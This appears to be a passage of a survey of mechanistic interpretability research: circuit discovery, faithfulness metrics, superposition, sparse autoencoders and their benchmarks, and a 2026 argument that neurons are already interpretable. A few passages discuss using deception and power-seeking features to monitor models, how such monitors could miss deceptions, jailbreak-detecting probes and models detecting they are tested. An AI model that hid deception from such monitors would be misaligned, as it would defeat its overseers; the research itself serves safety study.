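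Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make errors. If the model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name as well should cause mistakes. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives something away, and the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John instead reduced the share to 0.4%, so the longer text was not the cause. They admitted that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

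### Automated searches and a larger model

Wang and colleagues ran and interpreted a long series of experiments by hand for one kind of sentence. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching experiments. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), ACDC treats the model as a network of components and connections and works backward from the output. It patches one connection at a time and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If they hardly change, it deletes the connection. The components and connections that remain at the end form the proposed circuit.

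The ACDC algorithm recovered most of a circuit that researchers had already found by hand. This comparison is a useful check, but it assumes the earlier circuit is correct and complete. A person still has to choose the task, the sentences and the measure of success, and then work out what the remaining components do.

Importance scores for individual heads can miss parts of a circuit. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output departs from what average text statistics would predict. The name movers and three induction heads ranked high, but the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that supply them with information ranked near the bottom. A researcher who studied only the top-ranked heads would miss these earlier steps of the computation.

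GPT-2 small has only 117 million parameters, so it wasn't clear whether these methods would work in a large model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) applied them to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many. The paper studied how Chinchilla gets from the text of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. Activation patching and the other tools still worked, and the researchers identified a small set of heads and MLP blocks that produced the letter.

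Explaining those heads was harder. They seemed to use something like "the nth item in a list" to find the correct letter, but when the researchers replaced the usual labels with random ones, they found that this was only part of the explanation. The study shows that researchers can find the relevant parts of a 70-billion-parameter model without necessarily understanding them.

### Do faithfulness scores mean anything?

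A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the heads outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examines three published circuits, including the one for identifying indirect objects, and finds that small, reasonable changes to the ablation method often change the scores significantly.

One common formula, from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), shows how this can happen:

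faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

Suppose, for illustration, that the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated, has one of 0. If the circuit scores 3.6 when averages replace the other heads' outputs, its faithfulness is 0.9. If it scores 2 when zeros replace them, its faithfulness is 0.5. There is good reason to expect such a gap, because a head outside the circuit may add nearly the same vector to every sentence, and later heads may have come to rely on that vector, which averages preserve but zeros remove.

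The score also depends on which sentences are used to compute the average. In all of Wang and colleagues' test sentences, one name occurs twice. If they had averaged over those sentences, the ablated heads could still have passed the circuit information that a name was repeated. They removed that information by averaging over similar sentences with three different names. This was a sensible choice, but another researcher could reasonably choose differently and get a different score.

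The formula can also give results far above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M made of learned features rather than heads. The circuit favoured one answer much more strongly than the full model did. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that work against the answer, as the negative name movers do.

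Some results are more robust. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model learn from examples to add one to every sum. Whether these heads were ablated with zeros, averages or values chosen for each question, the model stopped adding one and gave ordinary sums. The choice of ablation method may not matter when the effect is that clear.

Another reply is to use better comparisons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 automatically discovered circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections. Every circuit did better than all 100 of its random sets, so the searches are finding something real. But beating random connections doesn't show that a circuit is the best available explanation.

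*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds that faithfulness can rank a worse circuit above a better one, even when both have the same size and come from the same search method. Researchers who rely on the score would then discard the better circuit after the search had found it. Changing the ablation method can also change which circuit looks better. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, therefore reports six kinds of evidence, including whether a search finds the same circuit again with different data. This makes it harder for researchers to pick a favorable score, but they still have to decide what to do when the measures disagree.

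These objections weaken the 87% figure for the indirect object circuit more than they weaken the account of its main heads, because that account also rests on attention patterns, the heads' weights and the successful prediction about repeated names. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small in November 2022. By the end of that month, the leading deployed system was OpenAI's ChatGPT.

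## Sparse autoencoders and the features they extract

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit through attention heads and left the MLP blocks intact. To explain those blocks, researchers needed to know what individual neurons do, and many neurons had no obvious single function. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic describe one such neuron in a small language model. It responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

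Such polysemantic neurons are awkward to use in an explanation. If this one is active, the text might be any of four unrelated things, and switching it off may disturb how the model handles all four.

The leading explanation was superposition, which some researchers disputed in 2026. It assumes that a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activations. In a space of 512 dimensions, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to each other. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network could represent far more features if their directions overlapped slightly. Each feature would then involve many neurons, and each neuron would take part in many features. The overlap would also cause interference, making other features look slightly active whenever one is active.

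### Two features in one dimension

To find out whether networks really do this, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on artificial data, so they knew in advance what the features were. Each input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list, h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

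h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

In the simplest case, there are two features and h is a single number. The network could store the first feature and ignore the second, or it could store both with opposite signs, using W = (1, −1). Suppose it does the latter, with b at zero:

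| Input x | Stored number h | Before ReLU | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.2, 0) |

The output is exactly right when only one feature is active, because ReLU removes the interference, but badly wrong when both are active. Without ReLU, the first two rows would also be wrong. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

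Sharing the dimension is therefore worthwhile if the features rarely occur together. Suppose the two features are equally important and each is active with probability p. If the network leaves out the second feature and always outputs its average value, the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both with opposite signs, the expected squared error is p²/3, since errors occur only when both are active.

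| Probability that each feature is active | Error if the second is ignored | Error if they share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

With these formulas, sharing is better when each feature is active less than about 57% of the time. Features of language are usually active much less often. Elhage and colleagues point out, for example, that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King.

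The trained networks also switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension, depending on how rare and how important it was. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the trained network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

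These results prove that superposition can occur in a neural network, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that neurons were still polysemantic.

They explained this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly in A and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. After this,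 Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to design models whose neurons each had a single meaning, and tried to untangle the activations of ordinary models instead.

### The sparse autoencoder

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers run the model they are studying on a lot of text and save its activation vectors from one place, such as an MLP block or the residual stream. The SAE then learns to rebuild each vector from a few features, while the model stays the same.

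The first half of the SAE, the encoder, measures how strongly each feature is present in an activation vector x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is a learned list of weights for feature i and cᵢ is a learned constant, usually called a bias. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, d, in proportion to these strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is another learned bias. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

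loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, so the SAE uses a feature only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh that addition. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every direction d at one. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

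In this invented example, the activation is (3, 1), there are three features, λ is 0.2 and b is zero. Each feature has a bias of −0.1 and encoder weights equal to its direction.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · activation | Strength f | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3.0 | 2.9 | (2.9, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.9 | (0, 0.9) |
| C | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.6 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Total | | | 3.8 | (2.9, 0.9) |

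The reconstruction error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the penalty is 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.76, so the loss is 0.78. Strengths of 3 and 1 for features A and B would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the loss would be 0.80. The penalty therefore makes the SAE slightly underestimate the strength of every active feature.

Feature C is needed because strengths can't be negative. A and B cover both dimensions, but they can't rebuild an activation like (−1.2, −1.6), which C rebuilds alone with a strength of 1.9. Researchers hope to recover this kind of description when a model uses three concepts in two dimensions and the concepts seldom occur together.

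λ determines how much detail the description keeps. If λ is 2, the loss for (3, 1) is lowest when A is 2 and B is zero, so the description omits B. If λ is close to zero, the reconstruction is nearly perfect, but training puts little pressure on the SAE to keep the number of active features small, and a list of a thousand active features is not much easier to read than a list of a thousand neurons.

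There is no agreed way to find the best compromise between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. The loss doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the features. Bricken and colleagues could not find a single number that did, so they relied on several indicators, including their own reading of the features. Later designs control sparsity more directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the k strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses how many to keep.

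### Splitting 512 neurons into 4,096 features

Several groups tried SAEs on language models at about the same time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Huben, Cunningham and colleagues reported that SAE features were easier to interpret than the directions found by comparable methods, and that training an SAE took orders of magnitude less compute than training the original model. Bricken and colleagues describe earlier work by the same group on a six-layer model, in which SAE features were substantially more interpretable than the model's neurons.

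Bricken and colleagues published the most detailed study in October 2023. They chose a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons because a feature's effect on the logits is nearly linear in such a model, and so easy to calculate. They trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were "dead" (never active on 100 million examples), and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million.

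For the main comparison, one of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He read examples of text that activated each one and looked at the tokens whose logits it raised. He then scored his interpretation on a scale up to 14 for confidence, consistency and specificity. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at the strongest examples. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not even guess what the neuron represented. These scores rest on one person's judgement of 162 features and neurons.

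One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated this feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone studying individual neurons would probably not have noticed that the model represents Arabic separately.

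Two results suggest that features reflect what the model does, and aren't just patterns in the training text that the SAE would find regardless. First, the features' effects on the model's output usually made sense, even though SAE training doesn't use that output. Second, when Bricken and colleagues trained another transformer from a different random starting point, the typical feature had a close counterpart in the new model, with a median correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.46 for neurons.

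As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights at random and trained an SAE on the result. They then had Claude write an explanation of each feature and use it to predict where the feature would be active. On this automated test, the median feature from the shuffled model scored higher than the median feature from the real one, although the human rater preferred the real model's features. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, which is easy to explain and predict. A high interpretability score may therefore mean only that a feature is simple.

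Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the MLP block's contribution to prediction the features capture. They replaced the block's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing the block. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the block's contribution, and an SAE with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. The researchers considered these percentages overestimates, partly because a model with no MLP block is a very poor baseline. A transformer trained from scratch with a much smaller MLP block can reach similar percentages.

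### Feature splitting

The SAE with 512 features had one feature that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features, one responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The difference matters because the tokenizer merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit is almost never another digit. The third feature puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. The model could evidently distinguish encoded text from other encoded data, an ability nobody had thought to look for.

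Other splits are harder to justify. One of the larger SAEs had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics. A person would more naturally describe "the" and "physics" as separate features that can be active together. The sparsity penalty may be responsible, since it is lower for one active feature than for two. But the model may also make better predictions by treating "the" in a physics text separately, because the two clues together narrow down the next noun more than either does alone. Bricken and colleagues thought the second explanation was at least partly right.

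Feature splitting makes it hard to say how many features a model has. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which a small SAE summarizes coarsely and a large one shows in finer detail. They also considered that some concepts might vary continuously, in which case there would be no correct number of features and larger SAEs would keep splitting them.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

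SAEs were not certain to work on a commercial model. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 times as many features as neurons, trained on one MLP block with 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. They thought training it might cost more than training the model itself.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They studied only the residual stream at the middle layer, because it is narrower than an MLP block, so training takes less compute, and because they expected the middle of the model to contain the most abstract features. They first trained smaller SAEs to decide how to allocate their compute, and found that the loss fell predictably as compute increased.

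| Features in the SAE | Dead features | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. This means the squared reconstruction error was at most 35% of what it would be if the SAE always returned the average activation. The features don't capture anything the model represents in the unexplained part.

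The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. It responded more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions.

Templeton and colleagues tested what the feature does by steering, which means holding a feature at a chosen strength while the model writes. When they held this one at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature's direction affects the output in the expected way. But the feature never reaches such a value in normal use, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the model uses it in ordinary text.

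Some features for computer code provide better evidence, because their predicted effects are more precise. One was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on errors such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues increased its activation on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they made the activation strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the result the code would have produced without the bug.

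Another feature responded to functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function to do the addition. When Templeton and colleagues increased its activation while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. The feature also had one of the ten largest estimated contributions when the model ran code that did involve addition, without steering.

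Templeton and colleagues then checked whether the SAE's features merely duplicated individual neurons. In a random sample, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. The researchers also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, write and test explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons. The explanations for features did significantly better on average.

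These tests mostly measure specificity, or whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. This matters for safety because they found features related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content, which might be used to monitor a model. A monitor would give false reassurance if its deception feature were inactive during half of all deceptions. Templeton and colleagues also cautioned that a model can have a feature for lying because it has read about lies, without being inclined to lie. Huben and colleagues had earlier described an "ambitious dream" of listing all of a model's features and so guaranteeing that it won't deceive anyone, but Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their own list was incomplete.

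### GPT-4 and the cost of reconstruction

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a k-sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. They changed the training so that few features died even at the largest sizes, whereas almost two thirds of the features in the largest Claude SAE were dead.

The GPT-4 study also suggested a more revealing way to express what an SAE loses, in terms of training compute. Researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, measure how well the model then predicts text, and estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts equally well. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 with reconstructed activations performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

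That figure sounds much worse than the 94.5% Bricken and colleagues had reported for their largest SAE, but the two come from very different models, and the choice of baseline also matters. Each further increase in compute improves a language model less, so a small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute. The abilities that set GPT-4 apart from a model trained with much less compute may depend on the information the SAE discards, in which case an explanation based only on the features would describe the weaker model.

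### Public collections of features

People outside Anthropic and OpenAI could not check most of this, because they had no access to the weights of Claude or GPT-4. Gao and colleagues released their code and a set of autoencoders for open models, but most academic groups could not afford to train SAEs on every layer of even a medium-sized model.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) was meant to solve that problem. Google DeepMind trained SAEs on its open Gemma 2 models and published the weights, along with measurements of each SAE's quality. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs. They use a function called JumpReLU, which sets a feature's activation to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This removes weak and possibly meaningless activations without shrinking the strong ones. The collection also includes SAEs of several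 sizes trained on the same activations, which lets anyone study feature splitting.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, did the same for the newer Gemma 3 family.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 31 July 2024 | 19 December 2025 |
| SAEs on every layer | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Gemma 3 with 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters |
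| SAEs on some layers | Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters | – |
| Versions for chat models | Some, for the 9-billion-parameter model | For every SAE |
| Other tools | One set of transcoders | Transcoders for every layer, and tools that span several layers |

The chat versions matter because the first collection mainly covered base models, which only continue text. To study why an assistant refuses a request or flatters its user, researchers need features from the chat-trained model. Google DeepMind (2025) hoped that outsiders would use the new tools to study problems such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. Researchers can use the transcoders, which approximate MLP blocks, and the multi-layer tools to trace how features affect one another.

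Other researchers can also use *Gemma Scope 2* to study their own questions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, uses it to study further training on example answers. But in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team that built the collection wrote that it had already "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" after disappointing tests of how useful the features are. In May 2024, when the leading deployed system was OpenAI's newly released GPT-4o, Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet.

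## Tests of sparse autoencoders and the dispute over neurons

Before 2025, researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations and how easily people could name their features. An SAE can do well on both measures and still be of no practical use. Several groups therefore tested SAEs against simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods usually did better. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went further and argued that researchers had never needed to untangle neurons.

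### Steering and detection on AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested two tasks, detecting whether a text involves a given concept and steering a model to include that concept in its answers. For each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept, and the Gemma models wrote ordinary texts for comparison. The detection test also included harder texts that used a related word in a different sense. A test for "Golden Gate Bridge" might include a text about a dental bridge.

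To test steering, Wu and colleagues added a direction for a concept to the model's activations while it responded to an ordinary instruction. A language model then rated the response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. A model that talked about the Golden Gate Bridge instead of following the instruction would therefore score zero.

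Sparse autoencoders were compared mainly with simple methods. Difference in means takes the average activation of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. LoRA trains a small number of extra weights on example answers. ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues, learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model toward it. The detection score below is the probability that a method rates a text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

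| Method | Detection (maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

A classifier that only counted words was much better at detection than the SAE feature whose description named the concept. This was partly because of the descriptions. An AI system had written them, and Wu and colleagues note that such descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss broader ideas. When they used the training examples to choose a feature instead, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

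Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that this result was unfair to SAEs. When they chose and labelled features with their own supervised method, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. This is an improvement, but LoRA was well behind prompting in the original results. The method also gives up one attraction of SAEs, which is that they find features without supervision.

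### Probes on 113 datasets

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features make better inputs for probes than raw activations do. There was good reason to expect they would, because if a few features stand for the right concept, a probe that uses only those should need less data and be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

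"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested SAE features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, mainly using Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" texts, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five standard kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

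Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the five standard methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score, once from the standard five and once from the larger set, and then compared the two choices on test data. This avoided the lucky wins that come from training dozens of SAE probes and reporting the one with the best test score. When training data was plentiful, they chose an SAE probe from the larger set for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the probes made overall results slightly worse.

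Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of their tests with scarce or flawed data, where the probes should have had the best chance of helping. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as uneven as 95 to 5, and up to half the training labels flipped at random.

They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 on English sentences (on the same scale as the AxBench detection score) and 0.64 after translation into French. It was never active on the French phrase. The description was correct for English but too broad, and the English examples could not have revealed this. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude did work across languages, so not every feature has this weakness.

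Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the difference came from a weak baseline. They first let SAE probes use each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text, while the baselines used only the last token. The SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text.

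Better SAE designs may not fix this. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing. They warn in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error, which the newer designs reduce, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a more specific task, detecting harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful intent in user prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. According to a summary of their post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and the SAE probes did worse. Linear probes also need little compute. The team gave SAEs a lower priority partly because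 of this comparison.

SAE features could be correct and still do worse than a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help probes only slightly. A probe trained on labelled examples of a concept can find the right direction without such a list.

### Random networks, synthetic data and random seeds

Other researchers tested more directly whether SAE features reflect what the model has learned. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, features from a model with shuffled weights had already scored higher on an automated test than features from the real model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers, which have learned nothing. Their interpretability and reconstruction scores were close to those of SAEs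 trained on real models.

A transformer with random weights still receives real text, so an SAE can probably find an easily described feature for the token "bridge" that reveals nothing about what the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics* therefore recommends routinely using random networks as a comparison and measuring how abstract the features are.

On artificial data, the correct features are known in advance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used such data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. This can happen when a few features are very common, because an SAE that learns those and little else will still reconstruct most activations fairly well. It will miss most of the rare features, which may be the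 ones that matter for safety work.

If features are the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should also find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features when they started from different random seeds. The rest may still be real if the model has more features than one SAE can hold and each SAE finds a different selection. But then no single SAE finds all the model's features, and a safety monitor that relies on one SAE could miss a concept that an SAE trained from another seed would have found.

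### Unknown concepts and DeepMind's pragmatic programme

The most persuasive defence of SAEs is that these tests used them for the wrong task. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to know what to look for, whereas an SAE can find a concept that no one had considered, such as text encoded in base64. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their own supervised methods need labels and suggest that SAEs could complement them.

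An SAE feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to labelling errors in CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, but it was also active on many sentences labelled grammatical. When the researchers read these sentences, they found that they often were ungrammatical. They then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. An earlier check with human readers had put the figure at 13%. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

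But they later found that the errors made by a logistic regression would have led them to the same bad labels. Similarly, in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, they used an SAE feature for punctuation to find that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, but the standard probe was also most active on punctuation. SAEs may still be convenient for this kind of discovery, because their features come with descriptions and one SAE offers many separate clues. It is hard to measure how much they find that other methods would miss, because there is no complete list of concepts to check against.

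DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, drew a broader conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes the team's change from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. The team proposes measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that can be run on today's models and stand in for the real goal. It still allows open-ended exploration, but recommends setting a time limit and checking the result with a proxy task at the end. It also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complicated only if those fail.

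*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet detects that it is being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. The programme is a reasonable response to the results of 2025, but a team that follows its rules would probably abandon a method that performed worse than a linear probe for years, even if that method might eventually explain whole models.

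### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because interpreting individual neurons seemed hopeless. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the startup Goodfire on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons, including evidence he had published himself.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014. In 2020, Cammarata, Chris Olah and others said the neuron mixed unrelated concepts because it responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, found in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round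 shapes suppress it. The Hindustan Times reports that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's. These extra cases are better evidence for his view than the new name is, because nobody would have predicted them from the label "cats and cars". On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

The 2020 work also showed a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and this became the original example of superposition. The idea was that later neurons could combine the signals from these neurons to recover the car feature. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this and that he knows of no other published example.

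He then retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to pack unrelated things together, those neurons should have responded to unrelated things instead.

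Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. thezvi quotes another case from the essay, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them too.

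The main evidence for language models is the preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

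### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

A pole is one of the two signs that a neuron's activation can have. In GPT-2 XL, activations hardly go below zero, so a neuron can be strongly active at only one pole. Newer models use a different design. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, describes it. Each neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, usually called the gate and the up value. It applies a function called SiLU to the gate and multiplies the result by the up value. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

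| Gate | Up value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

The first two rows, whose inputs are invented, show the neuron's positive and negative poles. The poles push the residual stream in opposite directions, so they can have different jobs. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may differ.

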